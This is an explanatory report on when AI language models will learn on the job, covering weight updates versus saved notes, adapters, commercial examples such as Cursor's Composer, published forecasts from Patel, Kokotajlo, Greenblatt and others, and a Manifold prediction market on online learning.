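# When AI models will learn on the job: the forecasts, the evidence and the record of past predictions

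## What it would mean for a model to learn on the job

In AI research, continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience, with lasting effect and without losing earlier abilities. People routinely learn this way at work, but the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly don't. Their developers finish training a model before releasing it, and nothing that happens while it is in use changes the model itself. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters have published widely varying dates for when this will change, partly because they disagree and partly because they use one phrase to mean several different things.

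In a much-quoted example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*) imagined hiring an AI video editor. He asked when such an editor would understand the employer's preferences, the channel and its audience as well after six months as a human hire would. If the channel publishes two videos a week and its owner makes ten corrections to each, six months of work produces about 50 videos and 500 corrections. The owner might ask the editor to cut a pause, leave a laugh in or avoid opening on the guest's career history. What happens to those corrections depends on where, if anywhere, the system stores them.

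### Training, then the freeze

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025), the leading models have more than a trillion weights, and their developers train them on tens of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

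The adjusting works by gradient descent. The model processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its output was, and then every weight moves a little in whichever direction would have made the loss smaller:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Dₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Dₜ for the batch of examples used at that step, and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, has one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training updates every weight this way, over and over, with fresh batches.

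The rule uses only the current batch. If that batch contains only the channel owner's cuts, no term in the formula protects the model's Spanish or arithmetic, which are stored in many of the same weights. The sharp loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material is called catastrophic forgetting, and *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It still happens in commercial work. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that when Thomson Reuters tuned models for its own tasks, the models got better at those tasks and worse at others.

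Developers usually train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, and post-training then uses smaller, more selective data, including people's ratings of the model's answers, to shape how it behaves. Afterwards, the developer freezes the weights and serves the same ones to everyone, so praising or correcting the model in a chat doesn't change them. Transformer points out that freezing the weights protects the product, because malicious users could otherwise teach the model to be racist, and enough well-meant feedback would probably make it forget its original training.

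Freezing a model's weights is a practice, and some researchers are trying to do without it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) summarises a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights edits its own. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. It is striking that a model can do this, but repairing known damage is quite different from learning a channel owner's taste.

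### What the video editor keeps

A frozen model can still adapt within a session. Its context window holds all the text it can use at once (the instructions, the files and the conversation so far). Adapting to that text without changing its weights is called in-context learning. Patel describes writing an essay with a model that made bad suggestions for the first four paragraphs. After Patel rewrote them and showed the model the rewrites, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good.

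The context window is large but limited. Transformer reports that several models have windows of one to two million tokens, and that the two-million-token window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro holds about 25 novels. The larger problem is that the contents are lost when the session ends. Some tools extend a session by replacing the older part with a summary, but summaries leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had omitted the reason for it.

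*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, offers a formula that covers the ways round this:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The weights are θ again. The letter s stands for whatever the system saves outside the weights, such as notes or reusable procedures, and e for the new experience, here a week of corrections. U is the procedure that turns the old weights, the old notes and the new experience into new weights and new notes. The counter n goes up by one each time the system learns something.

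If the model is frozen and nothing is saved between sessions, U does nothing. The editor may be quite good by Friday afternoon if the whole week fits in one session. On Monday a new session starts with the same weights as on the first day, and the owner has to explain about the career histories again. After six months, the 500 corrections have improved 50 videos, but the editor starts each session no better than it was on the first day.

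With saved notes, s changes and θ does not. Products already do this. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. The editor would start Monday by reading a file that includes "don't open on the guest's career history", and it would probably comply. Notes work well for rules that someone can state in a sentence. A feel for how long to pause before a joke, picked up over a couple of hundred small trims, is harder to write down. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. The comparison may understate how well notes work, since the "next student" here is an extremely able reader, but it does show which kind of knowledge they are most likely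 to lose.

In the remaining case, θ changes. The system turns the corrections into training examples and runs some version of the update rule on them. The owner's preferences then become part of the numbers that produce every later cut, whether or not a file mentions them. The result isn't guaranteed to be better, because the model might learn an accidental feature of the first ten videos or get worse at some other skill.

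Retraining a trillion weights for one YouTube channel would also be far too expensive, so most proposals of this kind use an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights added to a frozen model. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Schulman gives the formula W′ = W + γBA, where W is one of the model's original tables of weights, B and A are two much smaller tables, and γ is a scaling factor. Only B and A change in training. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, the adapter holds 128,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The provider can keep one copy of W for everybody and a separate B and A for each channel.

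### Four milestones

People who predict "continual learning" may have any of four developments in mind.

- Periodic retraining means releasing a new model version every few weeks or months, trained partly on records of use. It exists and is ordinary practice in the industry.
- Frequent shared updating means changing the weights of one model that serves everyone, daily or faster, using data from its work. It exists in at least one product, the code editor Cursor.
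- Per-customer updating means keeping separate weights for each customer that change automatically and build on earlier changes. It exists only in early form, at startups such as Engram.
- Human-level learning on the job means improving at a job over months as easily and quickly as a capable human employee does. No released system does this.

People disagree about whether periodic retraining counts as learning at all. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls it "release cadence, not continual learning", and *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes the same objection to a hypothetical new model trained each month on records of successful programming sessions. The channel owner, for example, might get a new version that is a better editor in general but still knows nothing about the channel.

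Frequent shared updating is further along than many people assume. Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trains this model on which suggestions users accept and releases new versions throughout the day, while most other providers wait months for a named release. The company then did something similar with Composer, its larger programming model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into a score, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and ships it if nothing has got noticeably worse. In a comparison on live users, the code edits stayed in place 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* nonetheless says that nobody ships "true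 online weight updates" from user data at scale. Composer seems to contradict this, unless "true online" means updating after every interaction, which Cursor does not do.

The evidence for per-customer updating is thinner and comes from the people selling it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's co-founder Jessy Lin says the company trains a model for each team, mostly through adapters, and is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Cursor is only "exploring" versions of Composer for particular organisations.

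*Continual Learning Exam* suggests that AI agents are still a long way from human-level learning and from the colleague Patel had in mind. It has 120 tasks, each a ladder of five assignments in the same job. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next, and can reuse what it learned. The weights stayed frozen, but the agents kept their notes. The best of 17 combinations of model and software, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and reached the top of 23.3% of the ladders. These figures are a loose guide, because an agent can fail from lack of skill as well as from not learning, and newer models may do better.

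### Why one forecast doesn't stand in for another

Forecasters usually give a median date, the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. Patel's median date for models learning on the job as well as humans do, in any white-collar work, was 2032. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both predictions could turn out right if Douglas had one of the easier milestones in mind.

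Success at frequent shared updating is little evidence that per-customer updating will work, because the two depend on different things. Composer learns from a vast number of users at once, and Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. The channel owner has only 500 corrections, and a method that works on billions of tokens may do nothing useful with 500 examples. Pooling corrections from many customers doesn't help when those customers want opposite things. If one owner wants the laughs left in and another wants them out, a model with a single shared set of weights can only settle on some average or rely on notes to tell the two owners apart. One reason Lin gives for separate models is that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what somebody else wants.

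Cursor has one new version to test every five hours, while a provider that updated its model separately for each of 100,000 customers would have 100,000 versions to test. Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, so it is easiest to use with open models and can't be used with closed ones unless their owners cooperate.

Human-level learning on the job is a different kind of milestone again, because it is defined by results rather than mechanism. Models could still be mediocre video editors even if every customer had a separate, constantly changing adapter, and a model with fixed weights and excellent notes could match a human editor. The field therefore need not reach the four milestones in order, although Patel expects a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learns as people do.

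### Does it count if the weights stay fixed?

A model with fixed weights could be an excellent editor, so people disagree about what counts as learning. Transformer takes the strict view that a model learns only when its weights are updated, and compares a model with a notes file to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who can only check his tattoos. Researchers have increasingly adopted a broader view. *Continual Learning Exam* accepts changes to the weights, to the saved material, or to both. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, counts memory, skills and protocols as well as the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, without specifying where the system stores what it learns.

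Some of this disagreement is about words, but whether a model can learn on the job from notes alone is an empirical question. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model with 8 billion weights, which worked on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. The only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level changed the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier behaviour. On tasks where the agent's earlier actions affected what it faced later, though, a running playbook of written advice and ordinary retraining both beat the unmodified model. The researchers concluded that prompts alone fall short in most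 settings. A larger model might well make better use of its notes, so the result shouldn't settle the question for the systems people use at work.

If notes count as learning, it is reasonable to say that a weak form of continual learning arrived some time ago, but most of the kind that changes a model's weights has not arrived yet. The rest of this report is mainly about when models in ordinary use will change their weights as a result of their work, for whom, and how well. Notes still matter because they are the main alternative, and the better they get, the less reason a company has to take on the trouble of changing the weights.

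## Predictions for 2028 and later, and the reasoning behind them

Most predictions that AI will start learning on the job in 2028 or later come from a small group of people, several of whom were responding to one another. Besides Patel, they include Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario; Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher; Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI; and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Two others, Adam Khoja and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and treat continual learning as one of its missing parts. Greenblatt is not in the table because he explained what is missing but gave no date.

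| Who | When | What they expect | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns on the job as well as a human, in any white-collar work | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work like a hired employee or intern | About a decade |
| Khoja | October 2025 | A public model that scores above 95% on a ten-part AGI test | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
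| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a human | 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI | 5 to 10 years (2 to 3 by October 2026) |
| Sutton and Khurram Javed | 2026 | Far better continual learning in neural networks | "The next couple years", they hope |

Only the first two rows are about the same milestone, so the disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo is the easiest to take apart.

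### Patel's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028

In June 2025 Patel said he would bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. He would lose if AI fell short of this in even one white-collar profession. An AI video editor that needed ten times as many corrections as a human wouldn't count, however good it eventually became.

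Patel saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing language models. He could imagine a workaround in which a model turns general feedback into practice problems with checkable answers and trains itself on them, but he thought this sounded really hard and might not carry over from one kind of work to another. When discussing a different skill, he also observed that ideas which look simple in hindsight take years to get working. By his count, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first reasoning model, although the central idea was only to train a model on maths and coding problems whose answers a computer can check.

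Patel's reason for choosing 2032 is much weaker. He wrote that seven years is a long time, and that seven years earlier GPT-1 had only just come out. That is a fair argument against a date as late as 2060, but it supports 2030 or 2035 nearly as well as 2032, and Patel called his own probabilities "super wide". He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030. He reasoned that until then, developers can keep increasing the computing power used in their biggest training runs more than fourfold each year. After that, they will run into limits on chips, electricity and money, and most progress will have to come from better algorithms, the easiest of which will already have been found.

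In a comment on Patel's essay, Kokotajlo agreed with most of it and said that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. His argument was mostly about the speed of AI research, and little of it concerned learning itself. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in about early 2028, which would speed up research on algorithms. AI would then take over all of the research at an AI company, and the pace would rise again. An invention that we might expect in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. Kokotajlo can therefore accept that continual learning needs several more years of research at the present pace, because he thinks AI will do that research in months.

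### How far one assumption moves the date

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this explains. Suppose the discovery comes at random, at a constant yearly rate λ, so that the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Patel's even odds, seven years after June 2025, fix the rate:

e^(−7λ) = 1/2, so λ = ln 2 / 7 ≈ 0.10

This works out at a little over 9% in any one year, and 26% by June 2028. Now suppose that automated coding arrives c years after June 2025 and multiplies the rate by k from then on. The median T, also in years after June 2025, comes when the accumulated rate reaches ln 2, which is the same as 7λ:

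λc + kλ(T − c) = 7λ, so T = c + (7 − c)/k

If automated coding arrives in June 2028 and speeds up the research tenfold, c is 3, k is 10 and T is 3.4, which puts the median at about November 2028. This is slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's date, though the calculation uses Patel's view of how hard the problem is and adds only one assumption, about coding. The median would be the end of 2028 with a sevenfold speed-up, March 2029 with a fivefold speed-up, and June 2030 if the research only doubled in pace.

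Each month's change in the predicted arrival of automated coding shifts the predicted date for learning on the job by almost a month. Kokotajlo's forecasting group defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and the project's next update reported slightly shorter timelines again. Assuming a tenfold speed-up, the first revision alone moves the date for learning on the job from about March 2030 to about November 2028, even though it contained no new information about learning on the job.

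Even people who doubt the speed-up have reason to move their dates earlier if they give it some chance. If there is a 50% chance that research goes ten times faster from June 2028, and it otherwise continues as before, the median is April 2029. At a 25% chance, the median is March 2030, more than two years before Patel's date. Someone who stays at 2032 has to think that the speed-up is very unlikely or that the problem is harder than Patel thought.

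The model is crude, since research wouldn't jump to ten times its pace overnight. Its assumption of a constant rate has little effect on the result. If the rate instead halves after June 2030, roughly as Patel expects for AGI, it must start at about 0.116 to keep his median at 2032. The tenfold speed-up then gives September 2028 instead of November.

### Whether automated coding would speed up this research

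There is good evidence that AI has made programming faster. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that a few months later he thought agents had barely worked before December 2025 but had since become reliable. An agent had built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

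If a weekend means 16 hours of work, that is 32 times faster. But research also involves having ideas, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If coding takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI makes coding 32 times faster (s = 32) and coding is half of the work, research goes 1.9 times faster, and the median for learning on the job is still mid-2030. Coding would have to be about nine-tenths of the work to get the sevenfold speed-up that Kokotajlo's date requires. His second step, in which AI takes over the rest of the research, therefore matters more than the first. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds the year's evidence on AGI timelines less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

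Even if AI takes over the thinking too, the experiments will still need chips. If training runs that nobody can shorten take up a fifth of the research cycle, no number of automated researchers can make the cycle more than five times faster.

Sutskever's account of past discoveries gives some reason to think chips matter less than this. He told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment, which he reckoned would equal about two of today's. If the missing idea can be tested on so few chips, a large company could test thousands of candidates at once.

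Patel replied that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Finding an idea may therefore cost much less than testing which of fifty promising ideas still works in a very large model. Patel also mentioned public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is more than Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the larger companies spread their computing power over many projects. He also thinks good ideas are scarcer than companies. If so, an AI that had good research ideas could help enormously with that shortage, while one that only writes code would help very little.

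Extra chips also don't remove the need to test continual learning over long periods. Patel's test gives the video editor six months to learn, so somebody eventually has to check whether a model improves over six months of work. Researchers can replay recorded corrections much faster, but the recordings show how an owner reacted to somebody else's cuts, and a new model will make different ones. They could also simulate the owner. Sutton and Javed, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, argue that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world and that people have to keep repairing it. They may be too pessimistic about office work, where a simulated client could be quite convincing. Still, a final test on real jobs would take months, and in the calculation above the gap between automated coding and the new median is less than five months.

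In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks the entire plan to have automated researchers discover how to build a child's ability to learn is confused. He finds it very implausible that researchers who lack this ability will work out how to build it, when people have been trying for the better part of a century.

This is less convincing than it sounds, because researchers can work out how to build an ability they don't have themselves. By January 2026, AI systems that couldn't learn as people do had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they have solved much harder ones since.

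Patel's other argument in that essay, based on how AI labs spend their money, is better. The labs pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to be good at Excel. Patel argues that most of this training would be pointless if the labs expected such researchers to find a general way of learning soon.

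One answer is that teaching a common skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for skills like using a browser, but says that most jobs depend on things particular to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train for it. Patel argues that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He is probably right, but the labs' spending doesn't reveal much about their expectations, because a company that thought general learning was three years away would still want to sell a model that could use Excel in the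 meantime.

### Greenblatt on what is missing

Greenblatt, who also replied to Patel in June 2025, thought Patel had overstated the difference between reinforcement learning and how people learn. Greenblatt's view is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague points it out or because they see the result, and then adjust. He thinks reinforcement learning could do the same, but currently does it less well for two reasons.

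One problem is self-verification. An AI video editor has to watch its own cut and judge whether a joke still works, and that judgement has to stay reliable when the model trains on it. Otherwise the model will drift towards cuts that it rates highly but viewers don't like. The other problem is sample efficiency, or how much the model learns from each correction. A human editor might hear "too slow" once, work out which of the week's choices it applied to and do better from then on. A model may need many more examples, which is a serious problem when the owner makes only twenty corrections a week.

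Greenblatt thinks both are matters of degree, which AI developers are used to improving, so on his view progress doesn't have to wait for an invention. He guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would already handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training itself, but nobody had turned this into an easy product. He thought the labs had higher priorities, because other weaknesses usually limited the models first. At the time, the models couldn't match what a human software engineer could do in three hours. They have since got well past that, so by Greenblatt's reasoning the labs now have more cause to work on learning than they did in 2025.

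Greenblatt's case is weakest on the rate of improvement. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that there wasn't great public evidence of recent algorithmic gains. He inferred that the companies had probably made some, because they had a strong incentive to and many papers reported improvements, though he found those papers hard to trust.

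### A lifetime of learning and a training run

Greenblatt also compared the computation in a human life with the computation in a training run. He put a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that computers count) and expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. Dividing one by the other gives

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

so one training run would use as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as a very capable person does, for about the same computation as a brain uses, its developer could give it thousands of lifetimes' worth of learning straight away. Greenblatt concludes that it would be vastly superhuman almost at once.

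No such model exists, so models will either keep learning less from each example than people do, or match people only by using far more computation on each one. Greenblatt expects the labs to make up for this with quantity. They can build many practice environments, use a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and teach a skill once before copying it everywhere. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning from limited experience. Kokotajlo expects the same order of events, although Greenblatt's median date for the world "going crazy" was around 2032, close to Patel's.

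Patel's milestone doesn't limit how much computation the model can use. A model would meet it by becoming as good as a human editor, even if it used a thousand times as much computation as the channel owner's brain would to learn from each of the owner's 500 corrections. So the milestone could arrive well before AI matches the brain's efficiency, and such a model might at first be too expensive for an ordinary YouTube channel.

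The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. That estimate, 3 × 10²³ operations over 30 years, comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ per second, and nobody knows whether it is right. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think, and that this could make the problem harder. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, one training run would equal about three lifetimes instead of thousands.

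Patel reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He argues that copies of a model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, so an AI that learns on the job might "functionally become a superintelligence" with no further improvement in its algorithms. Greenblatt thought this reasonable but added that it could take longer if efficient learning uses a lot of computation. Patel admits that forecasting human-level learning on the job for 2032 means forecasting "a pretty wild world" within seven years.

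### How big a discovery it needs

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) try to measure the gap by scoring models on ten human abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, but both got zero for continual learning, which the paper calls long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott think routine engineering will close most of the other gaps, but that continual learning needs a "standard breakthrough", about as big as the first reasoning models and much smaller than the invention of the transformer.

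Khoja gives even odds that a model's total score will pass 95% by the end of 2028, which would require progress in continual learning. A model with perfect marks on the other nine abilities would score 90%, so it would also need more than half of the marks for memory. That would be a large rise from zero, but the model might still be unable to learn every white-collar job as quickly as a person. Khoja's two dates also imply that the yearly rate of reaching the target roughly doubles after 2028, from about 0.22 to 0.46. Patel expects the yearly rate for AGI to fall after 2030.

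The evidence for "standard" is not very strong. Khoja and Hiscott point out that the labs are now putting serious effort into memory, and that executives including Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman have talked about it. This shows that people are trying, but not that the problem is easy. Their precedent is also o1, which Patel used to show how long a simple idea can take. Even if they are right about the size of the breakthrough, it could take two years or longer after somebody has the right idea, and we don't know whether anybody has it yet. Khoja has since become more confident, and credited the latest models in a later note on their essay, though he kept the same odds.

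Hassabis gave a similar diagnosis with a longer timetable. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, January 2026), he said that an assistant should ideally do more than keep a user's data in its context window, but that the technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". DeepMind had done something similar in games with AlphaZero, but he didn't know whether those methods would work in the messier real world. He thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. By October, *'It's Soon'* in the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis calls learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI, so the new estimate suggests he expects models to learn from experience by about 2029.

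Karpathy's ten-year forecast covers more than continual learning. He told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that agents also weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input and couldn't use a computer well, and that solving all of these problems would take about ten years. Continual learning could arrive early in that period without proving him wrong. When Patel asked why he hadn't said one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years seeing how people's predictions turned out. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

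Karpathy's feeling is based partly on history. He thinks AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early. Around 2013 many of them turned to game-playing systems, which he now considers a mistake. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed things more or less at random and was rewarded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. The same idea works today because developers start from a language model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. He suspects that agents may still be missing some part of that foundation. If continual learning is one such part, more work on the agents themselves won't supply it.

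In the same conversation, Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in its weights and in its context window. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits for each training token. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they fit Karpathy's description of the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the context as working memory. A model that learns on the job has to get the useful part of a day's work from its context into its weights.

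Karpathy later changed his mind about coding agents, but this only partly revises his earlier position. He was talking about whether an agent can finish a task, and an agent can do that very well without retaining anything it learned the day before.

Sutskever gives the widest range, 5 to 20 years from November 2025, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He thinks the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each action, because they can already tell when they are driving badly.

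Evolution may explain part of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, and that a machine could have one too. He told Patel that he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't evaluate them. His argument is a good reason to think the ability is possible, but it is very little help in predicting when it will arrive, which may be why the range is so wide.

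Sutton and Javed come closest to proposing an actual method, and they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "absolutely an algorithmic gap", and Sutton, in the same conversation, called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". They would give every weight its own learning rate, which the network would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example comes in. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that the network started with. Sutton hopes this work will produce a much better form of continual learning "in the next couple years".

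That would be around 2028, but it is an ambition for a learning algorithm, and Sutton has a company to build around it. Javed thinks a lab would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to use the method, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He also thinks results would get worse before they got better, and that the big labs are too tied to their products to accept that. If he is right, and the algorithm works in 2028, a model that anyone would want to use could still take several more years.

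### Patel's later revisions

In a December 2025 essay, Patel expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he expected it to be real progress. But he thought human-level continual learning might take "another 5 to 10 years", which means late 2030 to late 2035, a range that includes 2032. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

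Patel gave no new date in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), but he changed his mind about what would happen once models could learn on the job. In December he had thought that the first lab to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would soon see how the feature worked and copy it. He also expected the benefit of extra experience to tail off. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would notice anything important that the rest had missed. By August he thought that the leader would have a growing advantage, since the best model would get the most work and learn the most from it, and that customers would find it hard to leave a model that had months of experience with their business. If the labs now agree, they have a stronger commercial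 reason to be first than they had when he chose 2032.

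## Prediction markets, surveys and timeline models

The collective forecasts for continual learning come from very few people, even though a market price or a computer model's output looks more solid than Karpathy's feeling that something will take a decade. The most specific prediction market had 12 traders in May 2026, seven people answered the most relevant survey question, and three people wrote the latest update to the timeline model behind Kokotajlo's dates.

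### A market with five conditions

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on questions that other users write. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, and its price serves as the probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain by buying at 57%, and their purchase pushes the price up. The price settles when nobody with mana left to bet wants to move it further. It therefore gives more weight to people who bet more, even if they are no better informed.

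Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* comes closest to a market on models that learn from their work. Its creator, Samuel Knoche, will resolve it YES if a model meets five conditions before 1 January 2028:

1. It ranks in the top ten on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.
2. Ordinary users can get the learning feature. A research demo doesn't count.
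3. The model stores new information in its weights. Saved notes, retrieved documents and longer context windows don't count.
4. The weights change automatically during or after users' sessions. Training that somebody starts by hand doesn't count, and nor does a slower schedule such as weekly fine-tuning.
5. The learning builds up. A system that trains a fresh adapter each session and throws away the previous one doesn't count.

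The market opened with only the first three. Knoche added the other two in January 2026, after finding that Google already let customers train LoRA adapters on its Gemini 2.5 models. Knoche also ruled that the version that learns doesn't have to be the one on the leaderboard, so a developer could earn its ranking with a frozen model and sell the learning version separately.

Google's service is the easiest case to judge. A customer chooses the examples and starts the training, and each new adapter begins from the same base model. The new information ends up in weights, so the service might well have satisfied the original conditions, but it fails conditions four and five. Knoche said it wouldn't count even if Google let customers retrain daily on their recent conversations.

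Some experimental networks have layers whose weights change by gradient descent while the model is reading. The market's background notes list this technique, test-time training, among the approaches that count. But if those weights reset when the session ends, the learning doesn't accumulate across sessions, and the fifth condition should rule the network out. A trader who relied on the notes could easily bet the wrong way.

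The hardest case would be a top-ten model that its developer updated every few hours, as Cursor does with Composer. Each version would build on the last, and users wouldn't have to start the updates. Weekly fine-tuning is too slow to count and an update after every conversation is clearly fast enough, but a five-hour cycle falls between them. Knoche would have to decide whether that is fast enough, and whether adjusting a model to the suggestions that users accept counts as storing new information. If Knoche answered yes to both, the market could pay out on a model that had learned nothing about any particular customer.

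So a YES could mean either frequent shared updates or per-customer updates. It wouldn't mean human-level learning on the job, because none of the five conditions requires the model to learn quickly or keep its old skills. An AI video editor could meet all five and still need the owner to explain about the career histories a dozen times.

### What the price is worth

The Manifold price was 38% on 6 December 2025, with three traders. It was 36% eight days later and had reached 57% by 9 May 2026.

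That change is bigger than it looks, because the probability in a market with a deadline should fall as time passes without the event. If the event has a constant yearly chance of happening, as in the earlier calculation with Patel's date, a 38% chance of it happening by the end of 2027 would have fallen to about 32% by May because less time was left. On the same assumption, the median date implied by the market price moved from about December 2028 to September 2027.

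Very little trading produced these prices. Only about 50 mana changed hands between the two December prices, when Manifold was offering new users 1,000 mana to start trading. By May the total had grown to about 18,000 mana. But one trader had offered to bet 10,000 mana on NO at 50%, so the price could stay above 50% only if others took up that offer or the trader withdrew it. A couple of people may therefore account for most of the trading. The rules also changed between December and May, and the May price is now seven months old.

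Knoche opened a sister market with an earlier date, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* It stood at 25% in March 2026, with three traders. The sister market closes on 31 December 2026, but its written conditions still say "before January 1, 2028", so traders could be betting on different years depending on whether they went by the title or the conditions. The 32-point gap between its 25% and the later-dated market's 57% is therefore not a reliable measure of the chance traders gave to the event happening during 2027.

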